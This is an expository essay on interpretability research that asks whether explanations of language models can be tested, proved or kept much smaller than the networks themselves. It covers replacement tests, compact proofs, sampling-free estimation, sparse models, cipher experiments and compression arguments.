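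Explanations of language models do much worse. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI replaced some of GPT-4's activations with a sparse autoencoder's approximation. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. The autoencoder had therefore left out much of what the model learned from the extra training.

Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, tests an explanation by swapping activations between inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. If an explanation claims that some activations represent only the sound of a line's last word, then activations from a line ending in "day" should work equally well in a line ending in "weigh". If the loss rises after the swap, those activations also represented something else that the network uses.

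An explanation can be wrong about rare events such as rhymes with little effect on the average loss. Researchers testing an explanation of rhyme therefore have to measure the loss on the rhyming words.

### Rebuilding the behaviour in code

A replacement test leaves most of the network in place, and the network can make up for gaps in the explanation. Writing the explanation as a program avoids this problem, because a program has to state every step. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes work from the 1990s in which researchers sorted a recurrent network's activations into states and recorded how each new symbol moved the network between them. The result was a finite-state automaton, a kind of program simple enough to draw as a diagram.

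In 2021, Nick Cammarata and colleagues ran a similar test on neurons that detect curves in an image-recognition network. They built replacement neurons, setting the weights by hand to match their explanation. The replacements restored part of the accuracy that the network had lost when the original neurons were removed.

The program also has to follow the network's steps. Python's built-in `max` function returns the largest number in a list, but it would be a poor explanation of a network that does the same, because it doesn't show how the network finds that number.

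### Proving a bound

For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers, each from a different random start, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time.

The networks all use the same method. Each increase of 1 in a number's value multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, and the network copies what it attends to. If the input is 12, 40, 41 and 7, then 41 gets about 77% of the attention, 40 gets 23% and the others get almost none, so the output is 41.

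To turn this into a guarantee, the researchers wrote programs that read a network's parameters and return a number $b$, and proved that for any network of this type

$$\text{average accuracy over all inputs} \;\ge\; b$$

A proof for one particular network consists of this general argument plus a record of running the program on its parameters. The record makes up nearly all of the length, so the researchers measured length by counting arithmetic operations. They compared 102 strategies, including these:

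| Strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | $2^{47}$, about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat attention and copying separately, and check only certain simple inputs | $2^{25}$, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | $2^{21}$, about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement in how the proof bounds errors | $2^{21}$, about 2 million | 34.9% |

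The first strategy requires no understanding, so a proof is evidence of understanding only if it is short. The strategy is also impractical for anything bigger, since four numbers already give 16.8 million possible inputs. The second strategy produces a proof about four million times shorter and loses less than five percentage points.

The shorter proofs needed more knowledge of the mechanism. The researchers also found suggestive evidence that, for proofs of the same length, the guarantee is tighter when the explanation fits the network more closely. This gives a way to grade explanations without relying on how convincing they sound.

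The main difficulty is that a proof has to assume that errors from unexplained parts combine in the worst possible way. The explanation leaves out small irregularities in the parameters, in which the researchers found no structure, so the proof guarantees only 70% accuracy for a network that is almost always right. Suppose 100 unexplained parts can each shift a score by 0.1 in either direction. If the shifts are unrelated, they typically add up to about 1, but a proof has to allow for 10. The problem grows with the number of parts, and a language model has vastly more of them than these networks do.

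### Doing better than sampling

The Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, works on a standard that doesn't require a worst-case guarantee. The usual way to estimate a network's average behaviour is to run it on many random inputs. Under this standard, someone who understands the network's structure should be able to use that structure to make an equally accurate estimate with less computation.

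For example, suppose a single unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and the inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. One formula gives the average output, $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. Averaging 10,000 random runs instead would typically give an error of about 0.006.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, extended this to whole networks of such units, in layers without attention. Their method never runs an input through the network:

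1. It starts from the distribution of the inputs, which is a bell curve for each one.
2. At each layer, it calculates how the weights change the activations' averages and the way they vary together. The more precise versions also track higher-order quantities, called cumulants, which measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve.
3. It approximates each unit's response with polynomials, which make it possible to update the same quantities.
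4. At the last layer, it reads off the average output.

For networks with a fixed number of layers, $n$ units wide, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a typical error of $\varepsilon$. The best version of the method provably takes time proportional to only $n/\varepsilon^2$ when $\varepsilon$ is small enough. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling, in some cases by more than a factor of 100, across budgets spanning a factor of ten million.

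The method that calculates from the weights did particularly well on rare events, which are one of the main reasons for the research. If a network does something harmful once in a billion inputs, a million samples will probably miss it, but a calculation from the weights might still give a useful estimate of how often it happens.

All these networks had random weights, apart from a small demonstration of training. They had no learned solution to explain, and their averages follow from general facts about random numbers. A trained network has structure that a method would have to find and use. The approach also needs an exact description of the inputs, which nobody has for human writing. The researchers suggest board games, formal mathematics and simulated environments as suitable cases. Even there, an estimate could meet the standard without anyone being able to follow the calculation. It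 would show that the method makes good use of the network's structure, but not that a person understands it.

### Making networks easier to explain

If explanations of ordinary networks are this hard to complete, researchers can look for better parts to explain, or train a different kind of network.

Parameter decomposition takes the first approach. Most methods look for patterns in activations. This one splits the parameters themselves into simple pieces, in the hope that each piece does one job. In a version that Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey published in June 2025, the pieces of each weight matrix $W$ add up to the original:

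$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each piece detects one pattern of activations, $v_c$, and writes another, $u_c$, in response. A second network estimates how much each piece matters for a given input. During training, the method randomly weakens the pieces estimated not to matter. If the output changes, the estimate was wrong. The method is also designed to keep as few pieces as possible active on each input.

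Splitting a model's parameters into pieces has an advantage over sparse autoencoders, because the pieces have to account for all the parameters and the training procedure includes a replacement test. The method recovered known mechanisms in toy models, which is much easier than finding unknown ones in a large language model. Weakening pieces at random is also a less strict check than a proof, since it might miss the one combination of pieces that would change the output.

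OpenAI took the second approach. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues described language models whose weights are nearly all zero (about 999 in 1,000 in the sparsest models). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. Each unit then has few connections, so there are fewer paths to trace.

Researchers tested the models on short pieces of Python code. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another detects whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second neuron's output to copy its type. To check such circuits, the researchers fixed every part of the model outside the circuit at its average activation and measured whether the model could still do the task. The circuits were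 about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same loss.

Sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. At a given size, making the weights sparser made the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but keeping the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remained an unsolved problem. An explanation of a sparse model may not apply to the models people use, because those may do the same task differently.

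### What a rhyme explanation would have to pass

Suppose someone claims that a model represents the sound of the first line's last word, picks one or more rhymes at the line break, and then chooses words that lead to one of them. Each test of this claim would require something different.

The explanation would have to predict how the model ends the second line of a rhyming couplet when given new first lines. Its predictions would have to be better than those from a rhyming dictionary and a guess at the subject, which would already predict many endings. It should also work when the first line ends in an invented word or one with a misleading spelling, such as "bouquet".

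Interventions can test whether a model plans its rhymes. If it does, swapping the planned word between two couplets should change the last word and the words that lead to it, but leave the grammar intact. Removing the plan should make the rhyme worse. Jacopin separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that an intervention works at only one position, that this position is the line break, and that a plan is present there before the model writes the line. The Claude study has evidence for all three, but Jacopin could confirm only the first in small open models.

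Tests of an explanation need controls because an untrained network can sometimes pass them. Jacopin repeated his intervention on a network whose parameters he had shuffled, and the intervention made the target word at most 99 times as likely, compared with about ten million times in the trained network. The effect therefore depends on something the network learned, though not necessarily a plan.

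To test the explanation by replacement, researchers would replace the activations that supposedly hold the plan with the explanation's own list of candidate rhymes. The loss should then stay about the same on the rhyming words and on the words before them. Anthropic's replacement model for Claude did not meet this standard in the carrot couplet, because it copied the attention patterns from the original model and used error nodes to supply what it failed to reproduce.

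A program could combine a pronouncing dictionary with a list of words on the poem's subject and give a probability for each ending. It could not easily write the rest of the line, because that takes grammar, metre and sense, and language models are the only programs that handle all three well. More realistically, the program would choose the rhyme and the original network would write the words leading up to it. That would test the account of how the model chooses the rhyme, but not the account of how it writes the words before it.

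To prove something about a model's behaviour, someone would first have to define the inputs and the property exactly, for instance "after these 1,000 first lines, the model's second line rhymes at least 60% of the time". Checking every possible second line is infeasible, because Llama 3's vocabulary allows about $10^{51}$ sequences of ten tokens. Running the model once on each of the 1,000 first lines would estimate the rate to within a percentage point or two. To meet the Alignment Research Center's standard, the explanation would have to give an equally good estimate with less computation than those 1,000 runs, and nobody has done this for any behaviour of a large language model.

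## Explaining a model by the task it was trained on

We can also explain some of a model's behaviour by reasoning from its task and training text, without looking at its parameters. Biologists explain animals this way. Clark's nutcracker is a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year and digs them up months later, so it needs a good memory for places. Biologists can predict from this, without examining its brain, that it will do better on spatial memory tasks than scrub jays, which rely much less on buried seeds. Experiments have found that it does.

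McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, apply the same reasoning to language models and call it the teleological approach, from the Greek word for a goal. ("Autoregression" is another name for next-token prediction.) A model spends most of its training predicting the next word of internet text, so they ask what habits this would leave when someone uses the model for something else.

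### Three predictions

They predict that a model will do better in three situations, even on tasks where a simple procedure always gives the one right answer:

- The task is common in the training text, so the model has seen more examples of it.
- The correct output is a probable piece of text.
- The input is a probable piece of text. They expect this effect to be weaker, because it matters only when the model has to learn something about that particular input.

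The second prediction comes from Bayes' rule. For a fixed input,

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input}) \;\propto\; P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\;P(\text{output})$$

The first factor measures how well the output fits the input, and the second measures how probable the output is as text in general. If only one output fits, the second factor makes no difference. But a model that has learned a task imperfectly will also give some probability to wrong outputs, and then the second factor can determine which output is most probable.

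A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". Suppose a model has decoded "Are they now building a bridge of their" and only "bjy" is left. It has learned the cipher fairly well, so it gives "bjy" a probability of 0.9 if the word is "owl" and 0.01 if the word is "own". In ordinary text, "own" might have a probability of 0.5 at this point, and "owl" 0.0001. Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.00009 for "owl" and 0.005 for "own", so the wrong word comes out about 55 times as likely as the right one. If the model had learned the cipher so well that the 0.01 fell to one in a million, "owl" would be 180 times as likely as "own".

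These probabilities are invented, but GPT-4 did decode that "owl" as "own". McCoy and his co-authors claim only that the model should behave much like a system that calculates the two factors, not that it calculates them itself.

### The cipher experiment

A 2023 study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so its accuracies are now out of date. It encoded 100 sentences from a news site with each of the 25 possible alphabet shifts, and each prompt gave the shift and an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences correctly with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and about half with a shift of 13. It got less than 3% right with every other shift.

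The three shifts GPT-4 handled well are also the most common on the web. People use a shift of 1 to explain the idea, Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. Difficulty can't explain the results, because anyone who can shift letters by 1 and by 3 can shift them by 2, yet GPT-4 got only 2% right with a shift of 2. GPT-4 also did better with 1 and 3 than with 13, which frequency doesn't fully explain, since 13 is by far the most common shift in the web text the researchers searched. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may have had a different mix of documents.

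GPT-4 showed the same pattern on other pairs of tasks:

| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Make a word from letters of other words | First letters: 76% | Second letters: 3% |
| Calculate with a given number | Multiply by 9/5 and add 32: 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31: 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse order: 32% |
| Sort numbers | Ascending order: 82% | Descending order: 80% |

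The common calculation converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The numbers in the last row are a control. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. But it mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4's accuracy hardly differed between those two.

To test the effect of the output's probability, the researchers kept the shift at 13 and changed the sentences. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences, but only 13% when they had replaced some of the words with unlikely ones and shuffled the order. Its errors are better evidence than its accuracy because they tended toward more probable text, as predicted. For instance, it turned "otters" into "others". With a shift of 10, which it could hardly decode, it sometimes wrote a famous quotation instead of the message, once the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be", because it had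 little more than the probability of the output to rely on.

### Newer models

*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0, with similar results. All of these models answered directly, but OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, released in 2024, to reason in writing before it answers.

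McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1's accuracy still depended on the probability of the output. On the shift cipher, it rose from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. o1 did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones, but the gap came back when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when all the words in a list began with "i", o1 sorted them into alphabetical order much better than into reverse order. It was almost perfect at forming a word from either the first or the second letters of a list of words, but it used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters.

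*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o had to shift each letter of "udnler coptzh" back by three. The correct answer is "rakibo zlmqwe". GPT-4o described the method correctly and got the second word right, but it gave the first as "ranker", the only English word in its answer.

By 2026, researchers needed harder tasks. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 80 programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python, but no model solved more than 11% in any of five obscure languages, even with the documentation in the prompt. One of these languages, Whitespace, uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had 684,596 projects labelled Python and 125 labelled Whitespace.

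This is weaker evidence than the ciphers, because people designed these languages to be hard, while a shift of 2 is no harder than a shift of 3. Among the five languages, rarity doesn't predict the scores well. Befunge-98 had 86 projects and a best score of nine problems out of 80, while Brainfuck had 2,028 projects and a best score of five.

Sharma and Chopra's models could not run code freely. A follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave six coding agents tools to edit files and run programs. According to *Frontier Agents and Metaprogramming* (2026), a summary of that work, the strongest agents wrote Python programs that generated code in the obscure languages instead of writing it directly. This fits the teleological approach, since the agents turned a rare task into a common one, but nobody could have predicted this workaround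 from the training objective.

McCoy et al. claim only that some tasks are harder for a model than others, not that they are impossible, so a high score doesn't refute the claim. This also makes the claim hard to test. A model that gets everything right shows no difference between common and rare tasks, but researchers can always look for a harder pair.

### A request for an unusual metre

Trochaic hexameter, like a cipher with a shift of 2, follows simple rules but is rarely used in English. The approach therefore predicts that a model will keep to it less reliably than to iambic pentameter, and that its mistakes will tend towards common forms. A line might lose a foot, start on an unstressed syllable, or include a rhyme the user didn't request.

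Some of the evidence about verse fits this explanation. In the conversation Davis published, the user asked for unrhymed lines and ChatGPT rhymed them. Glaser's haiku are closely comparable to the ciphers, because the unfamiliar syllable pattern requires the same kind of counting as the familiar one.

The studies of models' default style support the prediction less than they seem to. Walsh, Preus and Gronski in 2024, and Heuser in 2025, found that models tend to write regular rhymed verse if the user doesn't specify a form. This shows which form models use by default, but not that they drift toward it when asked for a rare metre. Much published poetry of the last hundred years doesn't rhyme, so rhymed verse may not be the most common kind in the training text. The default might instead come from post-training, if the people or programs that scored the answers preferred poems that rhyme.

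A predictor that matched its training text would vary the rhythm about as often as human poets do, but Glaser measured the metre of GPT-4o's blank verse and found it much more regular than that of the eighteenth-century lines. This may be because a program that favours the most probable token at each step will pick the regular rhythm nearly every time, even if the model gives irregular ones a fair probability. But that is a guess made after the result was known, and it shows how easily someone can use the training objective to explain whatever a model does.

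A better test would be to ask the model to write about the same subjects in trochaic lines of four feet and of six, scan the results, and check whether the failed six-foot lines are closer to common metres than to other rare ones.

### Alice and Bob

Reasoning from the objective can also lead to describing the model in terms of characters. Gyges gives the example of a model trained on an argument between Alice and Bob. To predict the text, the model has to predict that each of them will keep saying the sort of thing they usually say. Gyges concludes that a good model has to run something like a "thin simulation of a person", and cites the essay "Simulators", which gave this view its name.

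The argument has the same form as the one about hidden states. If $c$ stands for the character who is speaking, an ideal predictor's probability for the next word is

$$P(\text{next}\mid\text{text}) = \sum_{c} P(c\mid\text{text})\;P(\text{next}\mid\text{text}, c)$$

Suppose Alice keeps bees and Bob is afraid of them, and a line with no speaker label begins "I've just planted some more". The predictor assigns a probability of 0.75 to Alice being the speaker and 0.25 to Bob. Alice would say "clover" next half the time and Bob one time in 50, so the probability of "clover" is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.38. If "clover" comes next, the probability that Alice is speaking rises to about 0.99.

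On this view, the model produces both Alice and Bob but is neither of them, so the question of what "the model" believes about bees may have no single answer. But a real model might rely on something much simpler than a simulation. It could get a good part of the benefit from a list of words that each speaker tends to use.

For an assistant, the relevant character is the assistant itself. Gyges describes a chatbot as autocomplete that has learned to continue text only as a chatbot would. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, explain how post-training can produce this behavior. Developers put a special marker before every reply in the training examples, and every reply carries out the user's request. The marker is not expected to appear in ordinary text, so the model can learn that whatever follows it should be a successful answer.

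Before post-training, nothing guarantees that a language model will continue a question with the correct answer. Textbooks often print a wrong answer in order to explain the mistake, so the model might answer a multiple-choice question with "C" and then explain why C is wrong. A grader would mark this as an error, even though it is a plausible continuation of a textbook.

Descriptions of this kind can be useful. Gyges observes that models tend to work better when users are polite, and that it sometimes helps to treat a model that makes mistakes as a confused person and explain the problem to it. But different mechanisms can produce the same behavior in a character. We would expect an assistant modelled on people to say that it carried the 1, even if it added some other way, and to give sensible reasons for mentioning clover, whether or not those reasons are true.

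### When the objective changes

McCoy and his co-authors left post-training out of their analysis because pretraining was much longer. Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers rather than probable text. Chan and colleagues point out that many studies of reasoning circuits used only models without post-training. They argue that findings about reasoning in these models can't be assumed to hold for assistants, which are trained on a different objective.

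Still, pretraining seems to strongly affect how well a model performs after later training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes models of up to a billion parameters that first learned to predict moves in human chess games, then trained on puzzles with reinforcement learning. A model's next-token loss from pretraining was a good predictor of its performance after a given amount of reinforcement learning. A model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern.

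Two studies differ on whether reinforcement learning adds anything new. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that in mathematics, reinforcement learning mostly selected among ways of reasoning already in the first-stage data, and the study found no new ones. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning helped models solve problems with more steps than any in their first-stage data. The gain was largest, at more than 22 percentage points, when the first stage included a few fairly hard problems, and small when it included many. These results are compatible if reinforcement learning combines familiar steps into longer chains without inventing new kinds of step.

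Behavior learned earlier in training can also persist after the objective changes. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) describes fine-tuned models that applied the usual rule to a problem whose rule had been deliberately changed. Explaining an assistant by its training therefore requires considering every stage, and outsiders often don't know what the later stages rewarded.

### One prediction, many mechanisms

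Someone who reasons from the training objective can pass de Regt and Dieks's test for the ciphers and answer some of Woodward's what-if questions, but can't say how the model decodes anything. GPT-4 might have had a separate table of letters for each common shift and nothing for the others, or one general method for shifting letters that worked reliably only for the shifts it had been trained on. Both would fit the accuracies. An intervention could distinguish them, because damaging whatever the model uses to decode a shift of 13 should also harm its decoding of a shift of 3 if the method is shared, but not if each shift has its own table.

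A mechanism may even have little to do with the task that people think they are testing. Chan and colleagues discuss a known circuit that handles sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to". It finds the names, suppresses the one that has appeared twice, and outputs the other, "Mary". The same rule would complete "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" with "C", because A and B have each appeared twice and C only once. A model could therefore reach this logically valid conclusion by counting repetitions. The training objective does not favour logic over counting here if both predict the next word equally well.

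## Whether an explanation can be much smaller than the network

Reasoning from a model's task gives short explanations, but it leaves the mechanism open. There is also an argument that no short explanation of the mechanism exists, at least for a good enough model:

1. Optimisation removes waste, so a perfectly optimised system contains nothing it could do without.
2. No exact description of such a system can be shorter than the system itself.
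3. People can understand only what they can hold in mind.
4. A large language model is far too big to hold in mind, so nobody could understand a perfectly optimised one.

Gyges predicts that when a more advanced system wastes nothing, "the map and the territory are the same size", and that if the system is also large, it will be impossible to understand.

### Tic-tac-toe and Go

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) makes a similar argument by comparing tic-tac-toe with Go. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a short set of rules that would do the same for Go. People have long tried to distil the game into instruction books, largely without success. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that any small set of rules would leave out a lot of information about how to play better.

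They expect a system that matches people at many tasks to be even harder to compress, because so much of what people know is unconnected facts. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and the ones in a famous song are red. Nobody could work out these facts, or the date of the Battle of Hastings, from a principle.

"The Bitter Lesson" (2019), an essay by the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, reaches a similar view. Sutton observed that in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, general methods that use a lot of computation had beaten methods that built in human knowledge. He concluded that the contents of minds are irredeemably complex, and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. But his evidence is about building systems, not describing them afterwards. Researchers found a short description of what the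 modular addition network does, even though nobody had built trigonometry into it.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott apply the argument to interpretability in "The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability" (2025). They compare AI models to other complex systems, such as the weather and the brain, and doubt that anyone can explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for a person to grasp. To understand a model, they recommend studying large-scale patterns in its activations instead of its neurons and circuits.

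### Whether trained networks waste nothing

Engineers regularly make trained networks smaller, which they could not do if the networks wasted nothing. They have three main methods:

- Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits. At 16 bits per parameter, the largest Llama 3 model takes up 810 gigabytes. At 4 bits, it takes up about 200, and models usually lose little accuracy from this.
- Pruning sets parameters to zero. In *SparseGPT* (2023), Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh removed at least half the parameters of models with about 175 billion, without retraining them, and the models predicted text almost as well as before.
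- Distillation trains a smaller network to imitate a larger one.

So today's networks are not perfectly optimised in Gyges's sense, which fits the estimate that models can store only 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter. But the waste may shrink as training improves. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar et al., 2024) found that rounding a model's parameters after training does more damage if the model has trained on more text, as we would expect if longer training makes fuller use of each parameter.

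Removing waste also leaves a model far too large for a person to read. A long novel is about a megabyte of text, so a 200-gigabyte model is still the size of 200,000 novels.

A network might be unreadable even if it is small. Lillicrap and Kording reported in 2019 that researchers could not readily compress networks that recognise everyday images to fewer than about 100,000 parameters. That many numbers would fit in a book, but reading them wouldn't explain how the network tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording also point out that people struggle to read even compressed networks that recognise handwritten digits.

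### Things that are incompressible but easy to understand

A description can be easy to understand even if nobody can shorten it. For example, a telephone directory might list a million people with random ten-digit numbers. Each number takes $\log_2 10^{10} \approx 33$ bits, so the numbers take up about 4 megabytes, and there is almost certainly no way to state them all exactly in much less. Yet anyone can understand the directory, because each person's number is next to their name.

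The example also shows a gap in the argument. Gyges predicts that the only correct explanation for *anything* a perfectly optimised system does will be the whole system. That doesn't follow from the system being incompressible. The whole directory has no shorter description, but one line of it explains why it gives a particular number for a particular person.

Gyges could reply that a language model isn't like a directory, because each word it writes depends on all of its parameters. In a network like Llama's, nearly every parameter is used to calculate every token. But most of them make little difference to any particular choice, since engineers can remove half of them with little loss in performance. When researchers changed a few features in Claude, they changed the rhyme and left the grammar intact.

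Lillicrap and Kording suggest dividing a system into compact principles and incompressible data. For a neural network, the principles are the training recipe without the data. They think people can understand this recipe, and perhaps how it turns data into a working network, even if nobody can take in the data itself.

That leaves the learned solution unexplained, but the same division might work inside it. For rhyme, the data would be a list of tens of thousands of pronunciations, which nobody can shorten much. The principle would be the steps by which the model identifies the sound of a line's last word, finds other words with that sound and raises their scores. The circuit researchers traced for the carrot couplet looks somewhat like this. Nobody knows how much of a language model can be divided this way.

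Lillicrap and Kording object that a compact model of a brain could not do what the brain does in any area where the world is complicated. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable and keep traces of their past only briefly, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. This is a good reason to doubt that features will average out the way molecules do. It is a weaker objection to a division into principles and data, because an explanation doesn't have to replace the thing it explains. For example, the steps for finding a rhyme can't produce one without the list of pronunciations, but they still explain how the list is useful.

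### Whether an explanation has to be exact

The argument also assumes that an explanation must be exact. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves a theorem about what happens when it is too short to be. Let $f$ be the function a model computes, and let $g$ be the function that an explanation describes. $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes a function, and $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the model. Then

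$$K(g) < K(f) - c \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; g(x) \ne f(x) \text{ for at least one input } x$$

To prove the theorem, suppose $g$ gave the same output as $f$ for every input. Then any program for $g$ would also be a program for $f$, so the shortest program for $f$ could not be longer than $K(g)$. This contradicts the theorem's assumption that it is longer.

This still allows for a short explanation, because $K(f)$ may be far smaller than the network. A network that adds modulo 113 without mistakes has many thousands of parameters, but a one-line program can serve as an explanation that gets every answer right. Nobody knows how large $K(f)$ is for a language model.

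The theorem also doesn't account for how long a program takes to run. A short program could play Go perfectly by following every possible continuation to the end and choosing the best, but it would never finish in practice. The contrast between Go and tic-tac-toe therefore depends on a limit on computation, like the limit in the definition of epiplexity. People have such limits too, so the existence of this short program doesn't make Go any easier to understand, and $K$ is the wrong measure of how hard Go is to understand.

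One wrong answer is enough to satisfy the theorem. Suppose a network gets all but one of the 12,769 sums modulo 113 right. An exact description of the network has to include the mistake, which takes about 20 bits. Leaving it out makes the explanation about 20 bits shorter but wrong about the network's answer to one sum. If the network instead got 1,000 sums wrong in no particular pattern, an exact list of the mistakes would take about 12,000 bits, and an explanation without the list would be wrong about 8% of the time.

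Rao also claims a much stronger second theorem: for functions with random outputs, an explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of outputs must be wrong for at least a quarter of the inputs. That can't be right, because an explanation could store three quarters of a long table of random 0s and 1s and guess 0 for the rest. About half of those guesses would be wrong, giving an error rate of only about an eighth. Accuracy therefore falls gradually as the explanation gets shorter, even when the outputs are random.

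An explanation can be shorter still if it only has to cover a small range of inputs. Suppose a function's output never changes by more than twice as much as its input. Then the output for one input is correct to within 0.02 for every input within 0.01 of it, so a single number describes them all. To reach the same accuracy over the whole range, Rao uses a grid of stored values whose size grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. This helps to show why a single poem might be much easier to explain than a model's ability to write poems. Although "the output hardly changes nearby" is accurate, it isn't informative. A useful explanation of "clover" also has to cover changes large enough to produce a different word.

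How much error is acceptable depends on what the explanation is for, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that someone must also choose how to measure precision. At the highest precision, an explanation would include a lot of noise. A rough explanation may be enough to steer a model, but not to guarantee what it will do. An explanation that is right 99.9% of the time would be excellent for understanding how a model writes poetry, but it might be useless for finding a rare and dangerous behaviour, because the missing 0.1% could contain every case of that behaviour.

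### How far short rules go

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, measured how well simple rules can approximate a language model. An N-gram is a run of N tokens. The rules predict the next token from how often it followed similar runs in the training text. For a pattern $\alpha$, the probability of token $t$ is

$$R_\alpha(t) = \frac{\text{number of times } \alpha \text{ is followed by } t}{\text{number of times } \alpha \text{ is followed by any token}}$$

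Each rule uses up to seven preceding tokens and can keep a token, drop it or allow any token in its place. Suppose "the tired dog" occurs 40 times in the training text and "slept" comes next 10 times. A rule that keeps all three words gives "slept" a probability of 1/4. A rule that allows any word in place of "tired" also counts phrases like "the brown dog", and might give a different probability.

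Nguyen trained a model with 160 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. For every token in 100 new stories, he found the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's and checked whether its top prediction matched the model's. He also tested a single rule that always uses the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs in the training text, up to the limit.

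| Tokens of context allowed | Best rule for each prediction | One fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 54.3% | 48.7% |
| 5 | 68.8% | 54.6% |
| 7 | 78.0% | 56.7% |

With a different measure of closeness, the best rules matched 79% of the model's top predictions. For a larger model trained on Wikipedia, they matched 68%.

These figures are high, but the best rule was chosen after looking at the model's prediction. With seven tokens of context there are 378 different rules, so some would match by luck. The fixed rule, which needs no such choice, matched only 57% of the time. Nguyen calls the rules descriptions, not explanations, because they don't show why or when the model behaves like one rule rather than another.

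Stating which rule applies to each token also takes a lot of information, about 8.6 bits if all 378 rules were equally common. Stating the actual next token with the model's help takes only about 1.6 bits on average. So unless a few rules account for most of the matches, recording the rule for each token would take more bits than recording the text itself with the model's help. The rules are short, but they also depend on counts from the training text, which has 480 million tokens.

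Nguyen also found that the model's predictions moved closer to the simple rules early in training. Later, they moved away from rules that use up to four tokens of context but kept getting closer to rules that use six or seven. This supports Gyges's prediction that better systems will be harder to explain, at least with rules of this kind.

The other result is more encouraging. Nguyen trained five copies of the model on the same stories in different orders. When the copies made very similar predictions for the next token, some rule usually described those predictions well, even if the preceding words were rare in the training text. He suggests treating predictions that differed between copies as accidents of a particular training run, which an explanation could leave out without losing anything the model had learned about stories.

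These rules can't account for rhyme. In the carrot couplet, even if every word is a single token, "it" comes nine tokens before "rabbit", so a rule limited to seven tokens can't use that word. Nguyen gives a rhyming poem as an example of text that needs more than associations between particular tokens. He speculates that rules about categories of words might work better, but he doesn't know whether anyone could write a short enough list of them.

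### The case for optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability research depends on a conjecture they call the principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong form, the conjecture is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a neural network, or of any other intelligence in a suitable class. In its weak form, it is that they can understand most of it. The principle allows people as much time as they need, along with good explanations, notes and other tools, so they don't have to hold the whole network in mind at once.

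The conjecture would fail if models relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which nobody could translate into human terms. An unfamiliar concept isn't necessarily alien, because people can learn new ones. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself the game, and showed examples to four grandmasters. Afterwards all four did better on new positions that used the same concepts. The sample was very small, but the study shows how to test whether people can learn a machine's concept.

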